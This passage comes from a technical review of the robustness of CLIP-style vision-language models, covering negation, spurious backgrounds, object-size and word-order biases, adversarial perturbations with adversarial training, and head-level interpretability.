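| negated captions and multiple choice | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

The row with original captions is the right comparison for the rows below it. Training on negated captions improved the search with negation by 9.8 points over the untrained model, but training on the original captions alone improved it by 6.5. Negated captions helped more clearly on multiple choice, where they scored 12.6 points above the original captions. Adding the multiple-choice training raised that score by another 7.1 points, though part of this gain may come from practice with the format, and it lowered both search results. The best version of CLIP still got nearly half of the multiple-choice questions wrong.

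The fine-tuned CLIP still compares single vectors, yet it scored 54.4% on the same questions, more than the 48.6% of Kang and colleagues' grid method. The comparison doesn't show which approach is better, because the fine-tuning used tens of millions of captions and the grid method about 20,000 examples. It does show that a single vector had room for improvement, which is relevant to the geometric argument.

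Training on negation can also go wrong. ConCLIP, an earlier model trained on captions from a fixed template, learned to separate negated captions from affirmative ones but gave nearly all the negated ones the same embedding, so it could recognise that a caption was negated but not what it negated. In the example with *g* and *d*, this would happen if the shared part *g* became so large that the dog and the cat hardly affected the embedding. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* likewise reports that some models collapsed after fine-tuning on synthetic negation and matched queries to unrelated images. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) concludes from the continuing errors of such models that the shortage of negated captions isn't the only cause, and that training must also compare images with texts differently.

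Models that answer questions about images, instead of computing a single cosine similarity, also had trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions, and accuracy dropped substantially when the questions contained a negation. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose, so newer and larger models may do better.

Users can often search for images without negated phrases. Someone looking for a beach with no people can rank images by "a beach" and then remove those that score high for "people". This needs a threshold for the "people" score, and CLIP may miss small figures in the distance.

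## Backgrounds and other misleading cues

Pictures of polar bears usually include snow, so CLIP can learn to match the words "polar bear" to the snow as well as to the animal. A probe for "polar bear" may then miss a polar bear on grass. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a dataset built to measure this effect.

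They took 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They removed photographs that were mislabelled or damaged, and those where the animal was hidden or small. Then they labelled each background by hand as snow, grass, water, sky or one of ten other types.

To choose the final groups, they classified the photographs with a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, using the prompt "A photo of ..." with all 1,000 ImageNet class names. They kept an animal if accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. The photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the animal's easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became its hard group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

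The model identified polar bears correctly 97.62% of the time on snow and 70.91% on grass. Its accuracy for vultures was 87.76% against the sky and 41.84% in trees, and for dung beetles 56.92% on earth and 17.02% on a hand.

The two groups of photographs can differ in more than the background. For example, vultures usually spread their wings in the sky and fold them in trees. Wang and colleagues also chose the groups by accuracy, not by how common each background is, so the hard photographs may be hard for reasons other than the background.

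### The drop in accuracy

The table shows accuracy on the two groups for some of the models. The CLIP models are all text probes. The last three models learned from ImageNet's labels and use no text. (VGG-11 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, a different design from the vision transformer.)

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
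| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.37% | 56.12% | 17.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 |
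| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

The first row overstates the effect because Wang and colleagues chose the groups by the accuracy of the model in that row. But every other CLIP model they tested also did worse on the hard group, by 9 to 24 points, so the difficulty isn't specific to one model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these cues than CLIP models. The difference is smaller between models with similar accuracy on the easy group. At about 85% easy-group accuracy, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 beats OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on the hard group by 4.7 points. At about 89%, ConvNeXt-L beats the DataComp model by only 1.6 points. At about 73%, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is slightly ahead of VGG-11.

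Even this small advantage may come from how the groups were chosen, since each animal's hard group shows it on the background where a CLIP model did worst. The bird-feeder photographs in the ImageNet audit had the opposite bias.

Larger CLIP models had smaller drops, and so did models trained on carefully filtered data such as DataComp. Training on more data without better filtering helped little. For ViT-L/14, switching from LAION-400M to the larger LAION-2B reduced the drop from 17.59 to 15.96 points. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold when they compare each model with the overall trend.

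Part of the improvement, however, reflects higher overall accuracy. The five LAION-2B models from ViT-B/16 upwards made between 1.7 and 2.1 times as many errors on the hard group as on the easy one, and this ratio didn't fall as the models grew. A small drop can also come from poor results on both groups. The accuracy of MiniGPT-4, which answers in text, dropped by only 8.26 points, but it was just 47.99% on the easy photographs with 20 classes to choose from.

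### Removing the background

If the background caused the whole drop, removing it should make the two groups equally easy. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), using a segmentation model to find the outline of the animal in each image. They replaced everything outside the outline with grey, cropped the image to the animal and enlarged it.

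For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between the groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so the background seems to account for less than half of it. The method used the correct label to pick the animal's segment. That label isn't available in practice, but picking the segment automatically gave nearly the same gap, 8.8 points.

Cropping and enlarging also removes differences in the animal's size, so some of the 6.5-point reduction may be unrelated to the background. Rubinstein and colleagues also tested AlphaCLIP, which takes the outline as an extra input, and its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. That result is weaker evidence about the background, because the background is still part of AlphaCLIP's input.

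*SwordBench* (2026) still describes the drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal as a sign that CLIP relies partly on the background. This is reasonable, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much CLIP relies on the background.

### Masking groups of patches

*Concept Regions Matter* makes a similar criticism using a different method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI). CCI estimates which parts of an image contribute to its score for a phrase:

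1. Sort the image's patch vectors into groups of similar patches with a standard clustering algorithm. On a photograph of a polar bear, one group might cover the bear and another the snow.
2. Block all attention to the patches of one group, in every head and layer, so the class token can't gather information from them.
3. Compute the score again. If *s* is the original score and $s_k$ the score without group *k*, the drop is $\Delta_k=s-s_k$.
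4. Repeat this for each group and divide each drop by the sum of all drops to get the group's importance.

Suppose the photograph scores 0.30 for "polar bear", 0.22 without the bear and 0.26 without the snow. Removing the bear lowers the score by 0.08 and removing the snow lowers it by 0.04, so the bear's importance is two thirds and the snow's is one third.

To test CCI, the paper replaced pixels with noise, starting with those each method ranked most important, and tracked CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell faster with CCI's ranking (area under the curve 0.181) than with the best competing method's (0.246). CCI seems to find regions that matter, but it can underestimate a cue that appears in several groups. If snow and ice form separate groups, for example, removing one leaves the other to support the same answer.

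The paper then sorted the errors of a CLIP ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal into types. For each error, it computed the importance map for the wrongly predicted class. If the map overlapped more with the background than with the foreground, the error counted as background-driven. For the remaining errors, the paper used GPT-4o to judge from the two class names whether the classes look alike, as "chimpanzee" and "siamang" do.

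CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The share attributed to misleading backgrounds was nearly the same for both, at 6.23% and 7.26%. These must be percentages of the errors, because the corresponding figure for similar-looking classes is 60.4%, which is higher than either overall error rate. As a share of all photographs, background-driven errors rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, which would explain only about a tenth of the 14.5-point increase in the error rate.

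This estimate is probably too low, because a change of background can make CLIP confuse similar animals. Suppose a polar bear on snow scores 0.30 for "polar bear" and 0.28 for "brown bear". On grass, the "polar bear" score falls to 0.27 and the "brown bear" score stays the same, so CLIP picks "brown bear". The map for "brown bear" covers the animal, and the two bears look alike, so the paper's method would count this as a confusion between similar classes, even though the change of background caused it.

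### Putting the same object in front of new backgrounds

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports a cleaner test, which changes only the background. It evaluates OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset that shows the same birds against water and land. Accuracy for waterbirds was 88.3% on water and 70.1% on land, while accuracy for landbirds was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. If the prompts used the names "waterbird" and "landbird", CLIP may have matched the words "water" and "land" to the backgrounds.

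*Concept Regions Matter* introduces a larger benchmark, COVAR, with 33 ImageNet classes that include objects as well as animals. An image-editing model placed 50 photographs from each class in front of 20 backgrounds, such as a railway track, a desert and a living room, which gave 33,000 images. (The rest of COVAR changes other things, including size and viewpoint.)

ViT-B/16's accuracy was 23.78 points lower on these images than on the originals. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. The editing model may also have altered the objects slightly, so the images don't perfectly isolate the effect of the background. Some combinations are far stranger than a polar bear on grass, so the average drop is larger than one would expect on ordinary photographs.

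The most frequent predictions for each background show which class names it makes CLIP more likely to predict. On railway tracks, CLIP often predicted "bullet train" and "freight car", although neither is among the 33 classes. The same objects appeared in front of every background, so the tracks must have biased CLIP towards these names.

The paper's results only partly support its claim that carefully selected training data reduces reliance on the background. The last column below is each model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors due to the background.

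| CLIP model | Training data | Accuracy | Background-driven, of errors | Background-driven, of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
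| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |

Training on DataComp gave better results than training on OpenAI's data for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, but clearly worse results for ViT-B/32. Model size made little difference here. With the same training data, ViT-bigG/14 made background-driven errors on the same share of all images as the much smaller ViT-L/14.

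### Why rewording leaves the cue in place

In the ImageNet audit, neither synonyms nor templates helped text probes handle spurious cues. A simplified version of the model that Wang and colleagues analyse shows why. Suppose every picture shows a polar bear or a brown bear, on snow or grass. Let *o* be +1 for a polar bear and −1 for a brown bear, and let *b* be +*μ* for snow and −*μ* for grass, where *μ* is how prominent the background is. In a share *p* of the training pictures, the bear is on its usual background.

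If both encoders are linear, a simplified form of CLIP's training weights each visual feature by how consistently it accompanies the word. The bear itself gets a weight of 1. The background gets *pμ* − (1 − *p*)*μ* = *μ*(2*p* − 1), so the score for "polar bear" is proportional to

$$s=o+\mu(2p-1)\,b$$

and the score for "brown bear" is the negative of this. With *μ* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.95, the background's weight is 1.35. A polar bear on snow gets a score of about 3.0 for "polar bear", and one on grass gets −1.0, so it comes out as a brown bear. A snowfield with no animal in it (*o* = 0) scores 2.0. In an image search for "polar bear", the empty snowfield would rank above the bear on grass.

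The background has this effect because the image embedding includes it and training has also given the class name a weight for it. A synonym such as "ice bear" gets much the same weight because it appears with much the same pictures. The phrase "on grass" cancels out if it is in both prompts, just as a shared template does. Adding it only to "polar bear" would make that prompt match brown bears on grass too.

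Four prompts, one for each combination of bear and background, would help. For a picture on grass, the two highest-scoring prompts would both mention grass, so the choice between them would depend on the bear. The cue-naming prompts in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* can work this way, but someone has to know which cues to name.

Rewording may also help when the name mentions the background. *Concept Regions Matter* includes an image of a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, which CLIP recognised from the surrounding water. Using the bird's other name, "dipper", would remove "water" from the prompt, but "dipper" can also mean a ladle.

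Wang and colleagues prove that training of this kind causes many errors on unusual backgrounds. Their proof assumes linear encoders, prominent backgrounds and a nearly perfect match between background and class, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in the real CLIP. They also ran an experiment with nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of the images of each kind had the background colour assigned to that kind. They trained CLIP further on captions that named either only the object or both the object and the colour. When tested on new pairings of object and colour, neither version was clearly more robust than a model trained on class labels. Naming the background in the captions was therefore not enough to make CLIP separate it from the object.

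### A red tint in melanoma detection

A trained linear classifier can learn to ignore a background, but only if the background is an unreliable cue in its training images. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares accuracy on ImageNet photographs that contain many of a class's usual cues with accuracy on photographs that contain few. Fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's fixed image encoder made the model significantly less robust by this measure. This is better evidence of how text probes and trained classifiers differ than CounterAnimal's comparison, because the image encoder stayed the same. But it concerns ImageNet's own cues, which a classifier trained on ImageNet is especially likely to learn.

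Dreyer and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from the image embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, a model for photographs of skin lesions. They trained it on 3,629 images of melanomas and 4,000 of other lesions. The classifier used no text prompt, so the results are not direct evidence about a probe such as "a photo of a melanoma".

They then split the embeddings with a sparse autoencoder, as in the ImageNet audit, and looked for the components that contributed most to the answer "not melanoma". Two of the most influential responded to a red or pink tint in the background.

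Dreyer and colleagues tested whether the tint affected the diagnosis by doubling the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had become more likely to call any lesion harmless. The average of the two accuracies fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, even though the classifier missed about twice as many melanomas.

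The correction starts by finding the direction in which red images differ from the rest. Dreyer and colleagues took non-melanoma images with high and low activation of the red component and subtracted the average embedding of the second group from that of the first. This gives a vector *u*. During training, they shifted each image embedding *x* by a random amount along it:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,(r-0.5)\,u$$

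Here *r* is a random number between 0 and 1, and *α* was 0.5, so the largest shift was a quarter of *u* in either direction. The shift changes the output of a classifier with weight vector *w* by *α*(*r* − 0.5)(*w·u*). This change carries no information about the diagnosis, so it only adds errors. Training can reduce them by making *w·u* smaller, which makes the classifier rely less on red.

With the new classifier, the same red tint lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. Doubling the red values also destroys some detail, especially on skin, where red values are already high. But lost detail can't explain most of the original drop, because both classifiers received the same altered images.

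The tint covered both the lesion and the skin around it, and redness in the lesion can be a sign of melanoma. After the correction, the red component counted slightly towards melanoma instead of against it. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the component responds to the lesion itself, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

One could also adapt the correction to a text probe by removing the red direction from the prompt's vector, which rewording the prompt can't reliably do. Dreyer and colleagues didn't try this, and it would remove redness as a cue in the lesion as well as in the background.

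## Changes in object size, position, viewpoint and image quality

The red tint in the melanoma test changed only one property of a photograph. Researchers have run similar tests that vary an object's size, its position, the camera angle or the sharpness of the picture while keeping the prompts fixed. Such a change can lower the right prompt's score or make another prompt outscore it, and either can happen without the other.

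Suppose a photograph of a mug scores 0.29 for "a photo of a mug" and 0.25 for "a photo of a bowl". If blur lowers both scores equally, the answer is still "mug", though the photograph may fall below a search threshold. If a photograph of the mug from above scores 0.27 for "mug" and 0.28 for "bowl", the answer changes to "bowl" even though the "mug" score fell by only 0.02.

Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, recorded both effects. They used an image-editing model to darken a dog's fur step by step and tracked the outputs of three classifiers trained to tell cats from dogs. The output of a classifier trained on ordinary pictures changed by an average of 0.0099 per step, and its answer stayed "dog". The outputs of two others, trained on pictures in which fur colour correlated with species,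 changed by 0.0109 and 0.0110, and their answers flipped. These changes were too similar in size to predict which answers would flip. The same method works for CLIP. Penzel and Denzler rotated toy figures on a turntable and tracked the images' cosine similarity to ten descriptions, which shows the angles at which a score drops and those at which another description takes the lead.

### Ten visual factors in ImageNet

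*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* is the broadest comparison. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested 84 CLIP models with text prompts and 127 ImageNet models trained without captions. The photographs came from ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation images with naturally occurring factors. They used the ten factors with enough images: pose, background, pattern, colour, shape, texture, subcategory, partial view, and objects smaller or larger than usual.

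A model with higher overall accuracy usually does better on every factor, so each model was compared with the trend across models. For example, if models with 70% overall accuracy typically get 60% on photographs with unusual poses, a model with 70% overall and 57% on those photographs is less robust to pose than expected.

By this measure, CLIP models did better than the others on subcategory, colour, shape, texture, smaller objects and larger objects. They did worse on pose and partial views, and about the same on backgrounds. Changing the prompts lowered overall accuracy in some cases but left robustness to these factors largely unchanged.

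These photographs are unaltered, and those with unusual poses may also have more clutter or worse light than the rest. The results therefore show which kinds of photographs are hard for CLIP but don't isolate the cause.

The training data also mattered. Models trained on LAION did better on shape than those trained on OpenAI's data, but worse on pose and background. Filtering the data usually helped. For ViT-B/16, accuracy on larger objects was 69% after training on LAION-2B and 80% after training on the filtered DFN-2B. But a ViT-L/14 trained on 400 million filtered pairs was eight points more accurate overall than one trained on LAION-400M, and still scored slightly lower on larger objects (74% compared with 75%).

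### Altering one photograph

COVAR, the benchmark that put the same objects in front of new backgrounds, also changes other properties one at a time. *Concept Regions Matter* made eleven versions of each of its 33,000 images: four scales, two viewpoints, a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, a shift in position, a crop and a rotation. Changes in scale or viewpoint and vertical flips reduced accuracy most. Rotating or shifting the object had little effect, and cropping improved accuracy slightly.

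These changes were made to images that already had new, often strange backgrounds. A smaller object leaves more of the background in view and a crop removes some of it, so the background may partly explain both effects. This could also be why cropping helped here, although partial views were a weakness in ImageNet-X. A crop around an object also enlarges it, whereas a partial view hides part of it. The benchmark has only one rotation per image, so it can't show how accuracy changes with the angle.

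There is evidence that viewpoint errors come from the image embedding rather than the prompt. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) fitted a linear layer to CLIP's image embeddings, using labelled images. On one dataset, the layer's accuracy was 89.62% for stable viewpoints, where a small camera movement changes the embedding little, and 73.97% and 63.19% for two groups of unstable ones. On the other dataset, the corresponding figures were 98.84%, 95.22% and 77.46%. Accuracy was lowest for accidental viewpoints, where the camera happens to hide an object's usual shape, as when a pencil points straight at the lens. Rewording the prompt can't recover shape information that is missing from the image.

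Tu and colleagues also tested six kinds of corruption on ImageNet photographs: fog, flash, two kinds of motion blur, and focus set too near or too far. The corruptions vary with depth, so fog is thicker over distant parts of the scene. At the highest severity, average accuracy was 34% for a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B and 42% for a ViT-L/14 trained on the same data.

They conclude that CLIP models with convolutional image encoders resist these corruptions better than those with vision transformers. Their evidence is that the convolutional models' accuracy on corrupted images rises more steeply with accuracy on the originals. But a steeper line can still be lower over part of the range. Suppose the convolutional models follow 0.8*a* − 0.20 and the transformers 0.6*a* − 0.08, where *a* is accuracy on the originals. At *a* = 0.7, the convolutional models lead by 0.36 to 0.34, but at *a* = 0.5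 they trail by 0.20 to 0.22. The slopes alone don't show that a given convolutional model is the safer choice.

All these results count wrong answers and don't measure how far the scores fell, so one can't use them to adjust a search threshold for blurred pictures. Using a second probe to find the altered pictures first is also unreliable. *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms* (2025) reports that CLIP and SigLIP are poor at recognising image rotations and changes in brightness or contrast.

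### Large objects dominate the image embedding

CLIP represents all the objects in an image with a single vector. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) measured how unequally it represents them. They rendered about 190,000 scenes, each with two to five everyday objects from a set of 72. In each scene they made one object larger than the others and varied its position. They then compared the scene's embedding with embeddings of single-object pictures to find which object's picture was closest.

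In scenes with four objects, each object would get 25% of the matches if the model treated them equally. The enlarged object got 65% with OpenAI's CLIP and between 78% and 87% with four models trained on other data. These are shares of the successful matches, not accuracies, and they seem to exclude every scene whose closest picture showed none of its objects. The percentages for OpenAI's model are consistent with a total of 23 matches, split 15, 4, 2 and 2 among the four objects. If so, a 95% confidence interval for the 65% runs from about 45% to 81%, which is wide but still well above 25%.

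Trained classifiers give firmer evidence. The supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope* describes linear classifiers trained to name each object from the image embedding. In scenes with two objects, the classifier for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 named the large one correctly 99.8% of the time and the small one 35.81%. For a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN data, the figures were 100% and 26.36%, so a bigger model with better data didn't remove the problem. These classifiers use no text, so the small object must be hard to identify from the image embedding itself.

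Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to how the class token gathers information. A larger object covers more patches, and in 8,000 scenes with one large and two small objects, the large one received more of the class token's attention.

The bias also appears when text probes are used on real photographs. For MS-COCO images with four objects, OpenAI's CLIP gave the best match to the name of the largest object in 51.49% of cases, and to the names of the three smaller ones in 24.87%, 13.68% and 9.97%. Size may not be the only reason, because photographers tend to place their main subject in the centre and in focus. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) gives examples in which a plane, motorcycle or bus dominates the picture and CLIP barely responds to "person", even though a person is visible.

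Even objects of equal size weaken each other's scores. If an image embedding is the sum of *n* object vectors at right angles, scaled to length 1, its cosine with each object is $1/\sqrt n$. One object scores 1, four score 0.5 each, and nine score 0.33 each. Kang and colleagues measured the same trend in CLIP and found that, beyond six to eight objects, the real scene was about as close to an object's name as pictures of random noise were. A threshold that works for photographs of a single umbrella may therefore reject most photographs of crowded streets that contain one.

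This is compatible with the ImageNet-X result that CLIP is comparatively robust to smaller objects, because that result compares CLIP with other classifiers on photographs that have one label each. A small bird against the sky has no larger object to compete with, unlike an umbrella beside a bus.

### Why the first word counts most

Text embeddings have a similar bias. Abbasi and colleagues took captions such as "pizza and apple and desk" and looked for the single-object caption with the most similar text embedding. For captions with four objects, OpenAI's CLIP matched the first object in 50.31% of cases and the second in 20.74%. A model trained on DataComp matched the first object in 71.13% of cases.

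CLIP's usual text encoder reads from left to right, so each word's vector can only use the words before it. This can't fully explain why CLIP favours the first object, because a version whose text encoder reads in both directions also favoured it, with 44.03%. Two sentence encoders trained only on text slightly favoured the last object instead, which suggests that CLIP's training on images is part of the cause.

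Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the bias starts in the images and passes to the text. People tend to name the largest object first, and in most of a sample of 200,000 LAION pairs that object came early in the caption. Training pulls the caption's embedding towards an image embedding in which the same object already dominates. The first-word bias also grew steadily between 2 and 10 billion training examples. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A direct test would be to train a model on captions that name the objects in random order and check whether the bias disappears.

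The bias is also less uniform than the paper suggests. The supplement reports much the same pattern with longer captions that describe each object in a phrase, but in its table OpenAI's ViT-L/14 matched the first of four geometric shapes least often, at 16.30%.

Newer encoders still give more weight to early text. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) put one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of detailed captions and found that image search got worse for CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The captions averaged 46.6 tokens and five copies add about 25, so the longest captions may have exceeded the text encoder's length limit. The results with one or two copies are therefore better evidence of the effect of position.

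### When both biases favour the wrong caption

Abbasi and colleagues then tested how the two biases combine. In one example, a scene contains a large toaster, a small car and a small hat. In the easy test, the right caption is "a toaster and a car and a hat", and the wrong one replaces the toaster with a truck. In the hard test, the right caption is "a car and a hat and a toaster", and the wrong one is "a toaster and a car and a truck". The wrong caption now begins with the largest object and ends with the one that isn't in the picture.

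A simple model shows what to expect. Let the image embedding contain the toaster with a weight of 0.8 and the car and the hat with 0.3 each, and let a caption give its three objects weights of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 in order. If all the object vectors are at right angles, the score is proportional to the sum of the products:

| Test | Right caption | Wrong caption |
|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.56 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.77 | 0 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.21 |
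| hard | 0.21 + 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.57 | 0.56 + 0.12 + 0 = 0.68 |

In the hard test, the wrong caption scores higher even though it mentions something that isn't in the image. A small object mentioned late contributes only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so leaving it out barely lowers the score.

The measurements follow this pattern. The last column gives results for the hard test with each caption split into one short caption per object and the short captions' embeddings combined.

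| Model | Easy | Hard | Hard, split captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 99.59% | 52.23% | 88.56% |
| CLIP trained on DataComp | 99.99% | 67.50% | 98.39% |
| CLIP with a RoBERTa text encoder | 99.98% | 64.75% | 97.35% |
| SigLIP | 99.49% | 72.36% | 99.05% |

NegCLIP, whose training was meant to make it attend to word order, fell from 96.82% to 46.94%. OpenAI's CLIP fell from 63.5% to 26.4% on MS-COCO photographs with captions rewritten by GPT-4o.

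The drop comes from object size as well as word order. The easy test replaces the largest object and the hard test replaces a small one, which would be harder to notice in any order. The split captions help separate the two effects because they give all the objects similar weights without changing the scene. They recovered most of the loss, so the first-word bias seems to account for most of it.

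Splitting works here because the captions are plain lists. Splitting a real caption would lose the information about who is doing what to whom. For a search, the simplest precaution is to probe for the small object by itself. Probing for "an umbrella" avoids competition within the phrase, though the bus still dominates the image. Scoring overlapping crops would reduce the competition within the image, but it requires one embedding per crop and creates a greater chance that some crop matches by accident.

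### Pixel changes chosen to do harm

Unlike blur and fog, which aren't aimed at any particular answer, an adversarial perturbation is calculated to make a model fail. It changes an image's pixels, usually by too little for a person to notice. The attacker works out how changing each pixel affects the score, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the model more likely to fail.

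Let $g_i$ be the slope of the lead of the right prompt over a wrong one with respect to pixel value *i*, and let no value change by more than *ε*. For small changes, the greatest possible loss is

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

because every pixel pushes the same way. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their typical effect is only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. If all *N* slopes have the same size, the attack is $\sqrt N$ times as strong as the noise. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which makes it 388 times as strong.

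For example, suppose each slope is 0.00002 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and *ε* is 4/255, or about 0.016. The attack lowers the lead by about 0.047, enough to overturn the 0.04 gap between the mug and the bowl. Random changes would typically shift the lead by about 0.0001, so a model can tolerate ordinary noise and still be easy to attack.

Adversarial training shows the model such attacks while it learns. FARE, one method for CLIP's image encoder, needs no labels. If $f_0$ is the original encoder and *f* the one in training, it minimises

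$$\max_{\delta}\;\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|^2$$

over many images *x*, where *δ* is any pixel change within the limit. The robust text encoders in the section on search queries use the same idea, with character edits in place of pixel changes. Because the objective protects the whole embedding, it should help with every prompt at once. Another method, TeCoA, uses labelled images and the text prompts of their classes, so its protection is tied more closely to those classes.

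The cost is some accuracy on unaltered images, as in the earlier caption search with both encoders made robust.

### Robust encoders on hard photographs

Models that resist pixel changes calculated to fool them aren't necessarily better at recognising naturally difficult pictures. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) compared ordinary CLIP models with SigLIP 2 and six robust CLIP models, four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA. One test used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unedited photographs that an older image classifier, ResNet-50, gets wrong. People recognise about 90% of them.

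The robust CLIP models scored only 34.17% on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP, although the two groups had comparable accuracy on ImageNet itself. They also did worse on RTA-100, the photographs with misleading words, scoring 31.6%. (The five undefended CLIP models in the section on written words averaged 55.1% on that set, but they had different sizes and training data.) SigLIP 2 did best on nearly all the tests.

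Jia and colleagues conclude that training against artificial perturbations doesn't help with natural difficulties and can make them worse. One possible reason is that an encoder that learns to ignore tiny pixel changes also learns to ignore the fine detail that may identify a half-hidden insect, but they didn't test this. The groups also contain different models, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The cleanest comparison would test one encoder before and after adversarial training.

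A third test set contains generated pictures of ten kinds of animals, such as green dogs in clothes on a foggy day. Ordinary CLIP's accuracy on these was 38.25%. The search for prompts to generate the pictures favoured images that fooled a target classifier but still had a high CLIP score for the right animal. The result shows that an image can score well for the right prompt and still score higher for a wrong one, but because of this selection it doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary pictures of animals.

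### A new dataset or a changed image

ImageNet-A contains different photographs from ImageNet, so a drop in accuracy reflects everything that distinguishes the two collections, from camera angles to the choice of subjects. Blurring a photograph changes only one property, so any change in the answer comes from the blur. Even then, overall accuracy can understate how many answers changed, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones, as many did when templates were added to class names.

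CLIP models that are more accurate across varied image collections also tend to be more accurate on images with ordinary corruptions. Tu and colleagues list twelve CLIP models with their average accuracy over seven collections, including ImageNet-A, sketches and video frames, and their accuracy under the most severe fog, flash and blur. The rounded values of these two measures have a correlation of about 0.99.

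FARE, which uses adversarial training, keeps a photograph's embedding nearly unchanged when an attacker alters its pixels, so a picture of a mug is more likely to still be classified as a mug. But this kind of encoder is more likely than ordinary CLIP to misclassify new and difficult photographs, even without an attack.

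## Using text probes to name parts of the network

Researchers use phrases to name parts of a network as well as to test photographs. They compare the output of an attention head, a neuron or a sparse-autoencoder component with a list of phrases and use the closest phrase as its label. If a head's output lies near "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval", for example, they call it a shape head. Someone who wants CLIP to ignore shape can then remove that head, but this only works if the label is right.

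### Splitting the image embedding into heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use the fact that each layer of a vision transformer adds its result to the vector it received. The final class token is therefore a sum of everything the layers added. The projection into the shared space is linear, so one can project each term separately. (The rescaling before the projection isn't linear, but the method computes its factor for each image and then treats it as fixed.) Before it is scaled to length 1, the image embedding is

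$$x=\sum_h c_h+r$$

where $c_h$ is the contribution of head *h* and *r* is the rest, mainly the MLP layers, which process each position separately. For a phrase with embedding *t*, the dot product $x\cdot t$ is the sum of all the $c_h\cdot t$ plus $r\cdot t$, so every head has its own share of the score.

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced a term with its average over ImageNet's validation images, which removes its contribution to distinguishing one image from another. Doing this to all the MLP layers at once lowered zero-shot accuracy by only 1.1 to 3.2 points in three models. Replacing all the attention layers except the last four also had little effect, so they named only the heads in those last four layers (64 heads in ViT-L/14). These tests measure only direct contributions, and an early layer can still matter by changing what later layers receive.

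### Choosing phrases for a head

Their algorithm, TextSpan, gives each head a set of phrases instead of a single label:

1. Record the head's contribution $c_h$ for many images.
2. Compute the dot product of each contribution with each phrase in a large pool.
3. Pick the phrase whose dot products vary most from image to image.
4. Remove that phrase's direction from the contributions and from the other phrases' embeddings, so that the next pick adds something new. Then return to step 2.

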